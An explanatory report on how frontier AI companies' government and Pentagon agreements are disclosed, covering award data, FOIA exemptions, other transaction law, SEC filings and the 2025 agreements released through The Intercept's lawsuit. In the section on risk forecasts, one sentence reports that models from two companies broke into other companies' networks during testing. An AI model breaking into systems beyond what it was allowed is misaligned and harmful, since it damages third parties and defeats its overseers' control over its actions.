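# Public disclosure of frontier AI companies' contracts with governments and security agencies

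## What do governments buy from frontier AI companies, and under what kinds of agreement?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. Since 2024 all four have signed agreements with governments, most of them with US agencies. The agency or company usually announces the deal, often with a large headline sum. The agreement itself, including the rules on what the government may do with the model, mostly stays unpublished or comes out later in redacted form. The largest known customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025 and uses both names in its documents.

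The simplest thing governments buy is access to a finished chatbot, which staff use much as a private customer would. When OpenAI (2025) opened its government business in June 2025, it also offered custom models for national security, hands-on support and advance information about its planned releases. Anthropic sells a separate line called Claude Gov, which it built for national security customers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements paid each of the four companies to develop prototypes for military and office use. Public testing institutes want access to models so they can examine them, and may pay nothing.

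### The parts of an agreement

The core of an agreement is the statement of work, which lists what the company must deliver. In an AI deal, this can include people's time as well as software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The deliverables they list include training seminars and tabletop exercises as well as prototypes.

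An agreement's ceiling is easy to confuse with its obligated amount. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the obligated amount is what it has legally committed so far. OpenAI's Pentagon award had a ceiling of $200 million, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million, about 1%, at the time of award. The four 2025 awards together reach $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

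The two figures for OpenAI's award remained far apart in later records. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award data, still listed about $2.0 million as obligated at its last update, on 31 March 2026. The potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the $200 million appeared only in the text of the original notice. Payments under any other agreement number would not appear in this record, so it cannot show how much OpenAI has earned from the Pentagon in total.

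Usage restrictions forbid or limit particular uses of a model. They may appear in the agreement itself or in a company policy that the agreement adopts. OpenAI, for example, announced in June 2025 that all uses in the Pentagon pilot had to be "consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". Anyone can read such a policy on the company's website, but the company can change it. The Intercept points out that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Whether a change affects an existing deal depends on whether the agreement adopts the policy as of a given date or as later amended, which readers can learn only from the agreement. Some agreements instead allow "any lawful use", which means the company sets no limits beyond those in the law.

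Model-access details cover which version of a model the company supplies, on which networks, to which users, with which safeguards, and who can monitor it. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by Impact Level, based on how sensitive the data on them may be. Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Level 6 is for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A company may supply different versions of its model at different levels, so the terms for one version may not cover the others.

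Access can also mean having the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that handing over the weights would be "a big deal", because the government could then do much more with the model. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer the publication's questions about the deals.

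Data terms govern what each side may do with the other's information. A British agreement with Google bars the company from training its models on government data, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. Anthropic expected its Pentagon work to include prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the department's data, so it matters who may keep and reuse the resulting models. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes tension between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and the permitted scope of use.

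A modification can change any of these parts. It is a numbered, signed amendment to an existing agreement, such as P00003, and can add deliverables, move dates or rewrite restrictions. One modification moved the end date of OpenAI's agreement from June 2026 to June 2027. Later versions of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements also added deliverables, though the government redacted the descriptions before it released the documents to The Intercept. A copy of the original agreement may therefore not show the terms in force a year later.

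People outside a deal are unlikely to have all of its documents. The agency's contracting office and the company each keep the final signed agreement and its modifications. Federal award databases list the agreement number, dates and sums. Even when a document is released, it may be unclear whether it is the final version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon released a text of P00003 that OpenAI, and then the government's own lawyer, said was not the final version, and that neither side supplied the final one.

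### How a model reaches an agency

A standard procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's general rulebook for purchasing. The Pentagon lists its larger awards in a daily notice. One of these, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), includes a line on competition for most of the ordinary contracts. For example, it records four offers for maintenance at an Air Force base and a sole source for a Lockheed Martin system. It has no such line for the three AI awards. HigherGov's record lists OpenAI's award as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable".

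Those AI awards were other transaction agreements, which are not covered by the standard procurement rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but legally binding way for the Pentagon to fund research and new technology. DefenseScoop described the four 2025 deals as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders as much as it needs during a fixed period. But the official notices, which are the better authority, list each one as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". The type of agreement matters because it partly determines whether an award must be published.

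Civilian agencies more often buy through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA negotiates a price with a company once, and other agencies then place orders. Its OneGov programme extends this to government-wide deals with technology companies, aiming to standardise prices and terms and reduce duplicate negotiations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. GSA announced a OneGov offer from OpenAI on 6 August 2025 (GSA, 2025) and one from Anthropic, open to all three branches of government, six days later (GSA, 2025). xAI followed in September at the lowest price to that date, according to GSA (2025). All three offers cost a dollar or less, so their prices are a poor measure of what the products are worth.

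Governments can also get a model through another company's product. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing on systems the government has already approved, and can offer AI models on them. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that Microsoft's service based on OpenAI models had clearance for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon award. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI later changed its agreement with Microsoft so that rival cloud providers could sell its AI to national security customers, and then formed a partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

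Unlike a cloud provider, an integrator builds a working system and puts the model inside it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, did this with Claude on classified networks. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates the Pentagon's first use of Claude to 2024, a year before Anthropic's direct award.

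Sales of this kind involve at least two contracts, one between the agency and the seller and another between the seller and the model's developer. The agency may never receive a copy of the second, even if it contains the developer's usage restrictions. The model can also change while the rest of the system stays the same. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all work on Palantir's Maven system had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven users were by then working with versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

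The loosest arrangement is a non-binding memorandum, in which both sides state what they intend to do, normally without any purchase. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to get access to new models for testing.

### The main deals, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to all four companies on 14 July 2025, and The Intercept dates all four agreements to that month. However, OpenAI's award appears in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), four weeks before the others. The department's July notice does not name xAI. The third award in that notice went to "AIQ Phase LLC" of San Francisco, which must be xAI's contracting entity, because the other three companies are accounted for and Axios'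 *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported that xAI confirmed its own award on 14 July.

The announcement of 1 May 2026 on classified networks initially named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Pentagon added Oracle hours later, and the current version of the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight. SpaceX is included because its merger with xAI brought it the Grok models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The announced "agreements" were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details.

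Anthropic was missing because the government had designated it a supply chain risk in February and March, after it refused to drop restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late August 2026, a federal district court ruled against the government on one of the designation's two legal bases. On 25 September, an appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

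In the table, a dash means only that the announcements and reports used here give no figure.

| Date | Parties | Route | Ceiling or price | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | Memoranda on model testing | – | Announcement |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services | Integrator and cloud provider | – | Announcement |
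| 16 June 2025 | CDAO and OpenAI | Prototype other transaction agreement | $200 million ceiling; $1,999,998 obligated | Official notice; redacted papers from the FOIA lawsuit |
| 14 July 2025 | CDAO with Anthropic, Google and xAI | Three prototype other transaction agreements | $200 million ceiling and $1,999,998 obligated for each | Official notice; redacted papers from the FOIA lawsuit |
| 6 August 2025 | GSA and OpenAI | OneGov, through the Multiple Award Schedule | $1 per agency | GSA announcement |
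| 12 August 2025 | GSA and Anthropic | OneGov | $1 | GSA announcement |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA and xAI | OneGov | $0.42 per agency | GSA announcement |
| 27 February 2026 | Pentagon and OpenAI | Amended 2025 agreement, for classified networks | – | Contract language that OpenAI published; redacted copy from the FOIA lawsuit |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon and xAI | Agreement for classified networks | – | Press reports; no contract papers from the lawsuit as of September 2026 |
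| Late April 2026 | Pentagon and Google | Agreement for classified networks | – | Press reports; no contract papers from the lawsuit as of September 2026 |
| 1 May 2026 | Pentagon and eight companies | "Agreements" for Impact Levels 6 and 7, type not stated | None stated | Announcement |
| 31 August 2026 | Pentagon with OpenAI and xAI | ChatGPT and Grok added to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, at Impact Level 5 | – | Announcements |

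The rows for early 2026 are based on several accounts. OpenAI described its deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it updated on 2 March with added language on domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions the separate deal for Grok, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) notes that news of Google's deal had come out earlier in the week of the May announcement.

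### What the official announcements contained

A reader could learn little from the official announcement that CDAO (2025) issued on 14 July 2025. Its four paragraphs, followed by a note about the office, name the four companies and give the $200 million ceiling for each and the purpose, which was to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". (Agentic AI carries out tasks as well as producing text.) Doug Matty, then head of CDAO, added that the work would extend to warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Most of the last paragraph describes other ways Pentagon staff could already use commercial models.

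The release omits the usage restrictions, model versions, safeguards, obligated amount and the networks on which the prototypes would run. It also calls the awards "contracts", so readers had to find the daily notice to learn that the Pentagon had committed about $2 million to each company under an other transaction agreement.

The companies disclosed a few more details. Anthropic gave the term of its agreement as two years, although the official notice estimated completion in July 2026, after one year. Google's announcement (Kelly, 2025) repeated the ceiling. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four models before the awards, an official replied with a general statement about "risk management practices" and declined to say more.

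The May 2026 announcement was no more detailed, though it concerned classified networks. It described permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense noted that it did not specify when the models would become available or what, if anything, the Pentagon would pay. SiliconANGLE could not determine which products the deals covered.

Outsiders ask for the contract terms because an announcement cannot show whether the limits a company describes bind the government. Company "red lines" matter only when enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026). Outsiders can check the contractual safeguards only by reading the agreement.

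## What does US law require to be published about an AI contract?

No general US law requires agencies to publish the text of their contracts. They must publish data about most awards, such as the recipient, the amount, the dates and a short description of the work. An outsider who wants the agreement itself usually has to request it under FOIA, and the agency may black out parts before releasing it. A few contracts also become public because publicly traded companies must file some of their most important agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

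### Award notices and spending databases

The Pentagon's daily notice is the quickest official source. In 2025 it listed awards worth $7.5 million or more, usually on the day of the award, with a paragraph on each. The regulation behind the notice is part of the standard procurement rules, which do not govern other transaction agreements, so the Pentagon appears to list those as a matter of policy. An agency that awards a standard contract without full competition generally also has to post its written justification, minus any confidential parts, but this requirement does not apply to other transaction agreements.

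Agencies enter their awards in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), which GSA runs. Contract data from FPDS feeds USAspending.gov, the government's public spending website. A record typically lists the recipient, award number, obligated amount, dates, product code and a few words of description. It also lists modifications, with their dates and any change in the obligated amount. Records don't include the contract text, and they have no field for usage restrictions or model versions. Pentagon entries generally appear only after 90 days, a delay meant to protect military operations.

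The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that agencies check their procurement data poorly. They are supposed to report on its quality every year, but of the 70 agencies that entered awards in fiscal year 2023, 34 did not complete the report or did not give GAO a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Agencies to Improve Procurement Data Reports*. MeriTalk reported that those 34 were mostly minor buyers, with almost $2 billion in contract obligations between them. But none of the 24 major agencies, which include the Pentagon, met every reporting requirement, and 19 missed the deadline. These findings are about the checks on the data and don't measure how many individual records are wrong. GAO also found that GSA had no plan or timeline for modernising FPDS, although it had retired 10 of its 13 older procurement systems.

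Subcontract reports could in principle show sales made through another seller. A company with a standard federal contract (the prime contractor) must report its subcontracts above a threshold of some tens of thousands of dollars, and USAspending.gov publishes the reports. They cover only direct subcontractors and need not include classified information. They also leave out long-term supply arrangements that serve several contracts, so an integrator that licenses a model for use across its whole customer base may have nothing to report. The reporting requirement comes from the standard procurement regulations and does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements.

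### The law on other transaction agreements

Two sections of federal law cover the type of agreement that the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI awards. The first, 10 U.S.C. 4021, lets the Pentagon fund research through agreements that are neither contracts nor grants. The second, 10 U.S.C. 4022, extends this to prototypes. Its definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which readily fits a chatbot adapted for military staff.

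Under Section 4022, the level of approval a prototype agreement needs depends on its expected cost, including all options. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the project meets the statutory conditions and that this type of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify the congressional defence committees at least 30 days in advance. The thresholds apply to each transaction separately, so the four AI awards, each with a $200 million ceiling, did not trigger advance notice to Congress. The statute does not require the Pentagon to publish the written statement, though anyone may request it under FOIA.

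After participants complete a successful prototype project, the Pentagon may give them a much larger production deal without a new competition, provided it chose them competitively for the prototype. It must notify the defence committees in Congress if it expects the follow-on deal to cost more than $100 million, but the section does not require any notice to the public.

GAO may also be able to examine a company's records, because a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally contain a clause allowing it. The clause does not bind a company that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, so it might not apply to a newcomer to government work. The contracting office can also waive the clause if it tells Congress and GAO why. One GAO review examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon and GSA.

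The main duty to inform the public comes from section 825 of the December 2021 defence authorisation act, reprinted in the notes to section 4021. It requires the Pentagon to record the participants, date and amount of every "other transaction" agreement. The Pentagon must also set up procedures for collecting this information in a public, searchable online database, except for agreements whose disclosure would raise national security concerns. The required information does not include the agreement's text or any limits on use. The Pentagon must also report to the defence committees every year. An older law required unclassified annual reports on the purpose, status and payments of prototype projects, but the last was due in December 2023, before the AI awards.

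Recipients of Pentagon research or development money, including companies, must generally state the dollar amount in their own public documents about the work under 10 U.S.C. 4027, which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements for recipients of research and development funds*.

These rules matter more as the Pentagon relies more on such agreements. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) put the Pentagon's obligations under them for prototypes and production at over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made these agreements the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway. GAO had earlier found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

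GAO judged the FPDS data reliable enough for totals but found gaps in the detail. The Pentagon could not say how many prototypes had led to standard production contracts, because it did not track this systematically. About half of prototype spending goes through consortia, groups of companies whose managing organisation is often listed in the database as the vendor. One manager, Advanced Technology International, is listed as the vendor for $15.5 billion over four years, most of which it passed on to others. This problem does not affect the records of the four AI companies' 2025 awards, which they received directly, but it would affect a search for AI work done by a consortium member.

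### One award in the public record

OpenAI's 2025 agreement, number HQ08832590012, is a good test case because its records are easy to find. The Pentagon's notice of 16 June 2025 gives the basic facts, and a commercial copy of the federal award data adds a few more. The table shows what these records include and what is missing.

| Subject | In the notice and award data | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The company, the agency and the agreement number | Any subcontractors or cloud hosts |
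| Money | $200 million ceiling; about $2.0 million obligated | Price per user or deliverable; payments under other agreement numbers |
| Work | A short statement of purpose | The statement of work |
| Competition | An entry that the award was competed | The number of bidders; the Pentagon's written reasons for using this type of agreement |
| Changes | Modification numbers, dates and sums | The new wording |
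| Permitted uses | Nothing | Usage restrictions and any company policy the agreement adopts |
| Model access | Nothing | Model version, networks, safeguards and monitoring |

Spending data is a poor tool for spotting changes like the February 2026 amendment for classified networks, which was probably the most important change to this agreement in its first year. If a modification alters the terms but commits no new money, its entry shows only a modification number, a date and a zero dollar amount. The 90-day delay can also keep even that entry unpublished until the public debate has moved on.

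Sales through other companies are even harder to find. When an agency uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, it pays Microsoft or a reseller, so the spending record lists that seller and may describe the purchase only as cloud computing. Similarly, a search for direct awards to Anthropic would miss the first year of the Pentagon's use of Claude, which came through Palantir. Agencies' inventories of their AI uses can show some of what the spending records omit, mainly for civilian agencies.

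### Requests under FOIA

FOIA is the main legal route to the text of an agreement. Anyone may request a record without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release it. The agency can take 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as when it must collect records from several offices. If it misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to court. An agency that withholds part of a record must still release whatever it can reasonably separate. Once people have requested the same released record three times, the agency must post it online.

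Actual waits can be far longer. The journalist Joseph Cox asked the Pentagon for a contract with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, the correspondence Cox published, shows that the Pentagon received his request on 6 December 2024 and had to answer by 7 January 2025. It later estimated that it would finish on 23 April. The correspondence ends with that estimate, and its status line reads "Awaiting Response". One request cannot show the usual delay, but Cox had identified the contract by its exact number. The Intercept had to sue to get its papers on the 2025 agreements.

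Four of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI agreements. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which could include the networks a model runs on or the missions it supports. An agency cannot use the exemption to withhold unclassified terms merely because they appear alongside classified ones.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. For example, *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data* (10 U.S.C. 130) lets the Pentagon withhold technical data with military or space uses if export law restricts it. The U.S. Air Force includes it in a list of such statutes and notes that it has held up in litigation. Details of a model's safeguards might conceivably qualify as technical data, but a price or a ban on domestic surveillance would not.

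Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, including drafts, recommendations and legal advice. It is a poor fit for a signed agreement, which is a final decision that the government has already shared with the company. But the agency can often withhold officials' notes on why they accepted or rejected a restriction.

The widest disputes concern Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the food stamp programme. For decades, many courts had allowed agencies to withhold commercial or financial information only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder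 for the government to get similar information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test 6–3. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether such an assurance is always necessary.

This helps an AI company that wants to keep its prices or safety methods secret, because it no longer has to prove that a rival would benefit from their release. The agency normally asks for the company's views before releasing such material, so the company can propose redactions. But a company that has published a clause, as OpenAI did with parts of its 2026 agreement, cannot easily call it confidential afterward. The exemption also covers only information that came from the company. A usage rule that Pentagon lawyers wrote is the government's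 own information, and for jointly negotiated wording, a court may have to consider how far the agency reworked what the company submitted.

A 2016 amendment to FOIA added the foreseeable-harm test, which allows an agency to use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Judges have disagreed about how to apply the test to Exemption 4. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a district court in Washington required the government to explain what harm would follow, such as genuine damage to the company's business. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a California district court held that the loss of confidentiality was itself the harm. Under the second reading, the test has little effect on company information, so the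 outcome of a request may depend on where the requester sues.

### The five-year shield for submitted papers

Section 4021 exempts certain papers that a company submits while seeking an agreement from forced release under FOIA. The exemption lasts for five years after the Pentagon receives the papers. It covers proposals, including their abstracts and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. Congress added the provision in 1997, and it was still in force in August 2025, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the code. The exemption should also cover papers submitted for prototype agreements, because the Pentagon makes those under the authority of section 4021.

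The shield's wording does not cover an executed agreement. Such an agreement is not on the list, and it is not something a company submits to win an award, because it is the award itself, created by both sides. The Pentagon's conduct is consistent with this reading. In the FOIA lawsuit, it released redacted papers on the 2025 agreements well before five years had passed, though a court ruling on the point would be stronger evidence.

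The law is harder to apply when an agreement copies or attaches part of the proposal. For standard contracts, a similar law stops protecting a proposal once the contract sets it out or incorporates it by reference. Section 4021 has no such exception, so the Pentagon could argue that a statement of work taken from OpenAI's proposal stays protected inside the signed agreement. Even if a court accepted that, the argument would justify withholding only the copied passages, not the price, the end date or a restriction that the two sides negotiated later.

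This protection also expires. The Pentagon must have received the proposals behind the 2025 awards by July 2025, so their protection will end by July 2030. Protection may end later for documents that a company submitted for a later modification. Once the protection ends, the agency could still rely on Exemption 4 to withhold the documents.

### Stock-market filings

A company that offers shares to the public must attach certain contracts to its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K requires this for contracts that are material to the company and outside its ordinary course of business. A contract to sell the company's normal product is usually ordinary business, but the company must still file it if the business substantially depends on that contract, for instance if it accounts for most of the company's sales. The company may black out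 terms that are not material and that it treats as private, without first asking the SEC.

The 2025 Pentagon agreements are unlikely to meet this standard. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites reported revenue of $4.8 billion for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon obligated at the time of award is about 0.04% of that. Even the full $200 million ceiling, which could be spread over two years, is about 4% of that quarter's revenue. The share would be smaller for Google's parent company. Accounting rules also require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, counting the whole federal government as one customer. These awards would fall far below that threshold.

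Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company files before first selling shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a search of the SEC's database on 6 September found no public version. The press reported some of the contents before the filing became public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) noted the same day that the warning went beyond federal contracts.

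Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, states on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. One of them is the dispute with the Pentagon, which Anthropic expects could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company can warn investors of such harm without disclosing the terms of the underlying agreement.

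A contract sometimes becomes public through the other party's filing. Augment notes that a computing contract between Anthropic and xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, appeared in SpaceX's filing but not in Anthropic's. One month of that contract is worth more than six times the ceiling of either company's 2025 Pentagon award. A commitment of that size clearly matters to investors. A government agreement can raise serious questions about surveillance or weapons but bring in too little money for securities law to require its publication.

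## What did the released 2025 Pentagon agreements reveal?

The text of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public through a FOIA lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group. The Intercept published two articles about the documents on 8 September 2026. The documents show that the companies agreed to advise and train the military as well as build software for it. The government redacted much of the detail, including the whole oversight section in the February 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement. One released passage, about models that would rarely refuse military requests, may never have taken effect.

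### What the lawsuit produced

The Intercept asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contract documents, excluding drafts. The Pentagon released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering all four agreements and some later amendments. The Intercept links to the documents on LASST's website, so readers can compare the articles with the released text.

Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026, covers the use of a model on classified networks. When the articles appeared, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents on the other companies. The government also still had to provide a corrected version of an earlier OpenAI modification, and its lawyer could not give a definite date.

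Even a complete release would leave large gaps, because the documents concern only the four companies that won awards in 2025. They don't cover Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle or Reflection, which are five of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement on classified networks. Senator Warren (2026) wrote in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had announced the eight deals with virtually no contract details and had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

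The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles, and it discloses this in both pieces. The lawsuit is a reason to read the Intercept's interpretations with some care, but it does not affect the contract language, which anyone can look up.

### Prototypes and shared information

Under the 2025 agreements, each company was to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and warfighting. According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now uses on classified networks.

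In its June 2025 announcement, OpenAI had described its award in milder terms, saying the pilot would help the Pentagon transform its administration and citing examples such as health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the company would "prototype agentic workflows", which the publication compared to virtual assistants handling mundane tasks. However, the official award notice had already mentioned warfighting, so the military purpose was public before the lawsuit. The released papers mainly add detail about how closely the companies and the military would work together.

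Much of that detail is in an "information sharing" provision, which appears in all four agreements. It allows the Pentagon to give the companies:

- datasets for testing models on military tasks
- briefings on military missions and threats
- plans and strategies for adopting AI

In return, the companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies and to brief officials on how well their models perform, how customers use them and how the technology is likely to develop. Under its agreement, Google will "inform" the strategy of both the Pentagon and CDAO.

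This arrangement is useful because a company cannot easily adapt a model to military work without knowing what the work involves, and officials need to understand a model's weaknesses before they rely on it. But it also means that suppliers advise a customer on how to adopt their own products, and may see the customer's future plans in the process. The provision sets out what the two sides may share, but The Intercept does not report how much they have shared.

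All four agreements contain a sentence describing the hoped-for result as "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' later claims to have firm red lines on autonomous weapons, because the contracts they had already signed were, as Goodfriend reads them, to build "autonomous systems" for the military.

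The quoted sentence is weak evidence that any company agreed to build an autonomous weapon. It names autonomous systems as one area in which the companies might improve their models, and the term can cover unarmed drones or software agents as well as weapons. The papers better support Goodfriend's broader point that the companies were more closely involved in military AI development than the public knew.

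### Training and risk forecasts

The companies also agreed to provide training, including seminars, technical briefings and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through a simulated situation. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join Pentagon staff in the exercises.

According to Google's papers, its work would include leading several seminars on "responsible AI" and briefing the Pentagon, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI. Google's public description, as summarised in Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, had covered the company's AI chips, software for running agents and a version of its cloud cut off from the internet, but not the seminars or briefings.

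All four companies were also scheduled to provide risk forecasts, which are predictions of the dangers that their next models or features might create. The contracts' stated reason is that the companies have a clear view of coming developments and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* had already mentioned in 2025 that Anthropic would contribute risk forecasting. The released papers show that the other three companies' contracts included it too.

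Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to this part of the agreements, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. In Khlaaf's view, the forecasts published so far contain little evidence and favour dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, over more ordinary failures. Khlaaf also pointed to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether the two companies were fit to design safeguards for others.

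The companies can test a model months before its release, so they know things about it that nobody else does, and the Pentagon would be worse informed without their forecasts. However, a forecast is more useful if someone without a stake in the sale can check it, and The Intercept reports no term that provides for such a check. Khlaaf prefers independent assessment.

### Engineers in military units

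OpenAI's 27 February amendment added company engineers to the deal. They would help government staff install and use the system, and the Pentagon could place them in "warfighting support settings". The clause's examples include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations around the world.

The clause allows engineers to be deployed in these places but does not show that any have gone. The visible text also does not establish what influence they would have. An engineer working alongside a military unit might notice a use that the agreement forbids, but might also help the unit find new uses for the model, the kind of collaboration Goodfriend finds most notable in the papers.

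### How the four agreements differ

The four agreements share much of their wording. The table shows where The Intercept found a term.

| Term | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Two-way information sharing | All four companies |
| Tabletop exercises | All four |
| Risk forecasting | All four |
| Refinement of models for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | All four |
| Briefings on adversaries' use of AI | Google |
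| Several seminars on responsible AI | Google |
| Engineers in military units | OpenAI, 27 February 2026 version |
| "System Oversight" section | OpenAI, 27 February 2026 version |
| Task on "OpenAI Mission Models" | OpenAI, disputed text of P00003 and 27 February 2026 version |

The Intercept gives the Google terms as examples, so the other agreements may contain similar ones. The last three rows are also an uneven comparison because they come from OpenAI's later modifications, and the Pentagon has not released the matching Google and xAI agreements for classified networks. The Intercept found no oversight section in any of the Google or xAI papers it received, but the papers it has not received could contain one.

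### The sums and the next stage

The Intercept describes each agreement as worth up to $200 million. The official notice for OpenAI's award, which HigherGov reproduces, lists only about $2 million as obligated at the time. Neither of The Intercept's articles gives prices for individual tasks, so a reader cannot tell how much of the money was for software and how much for advice and training.

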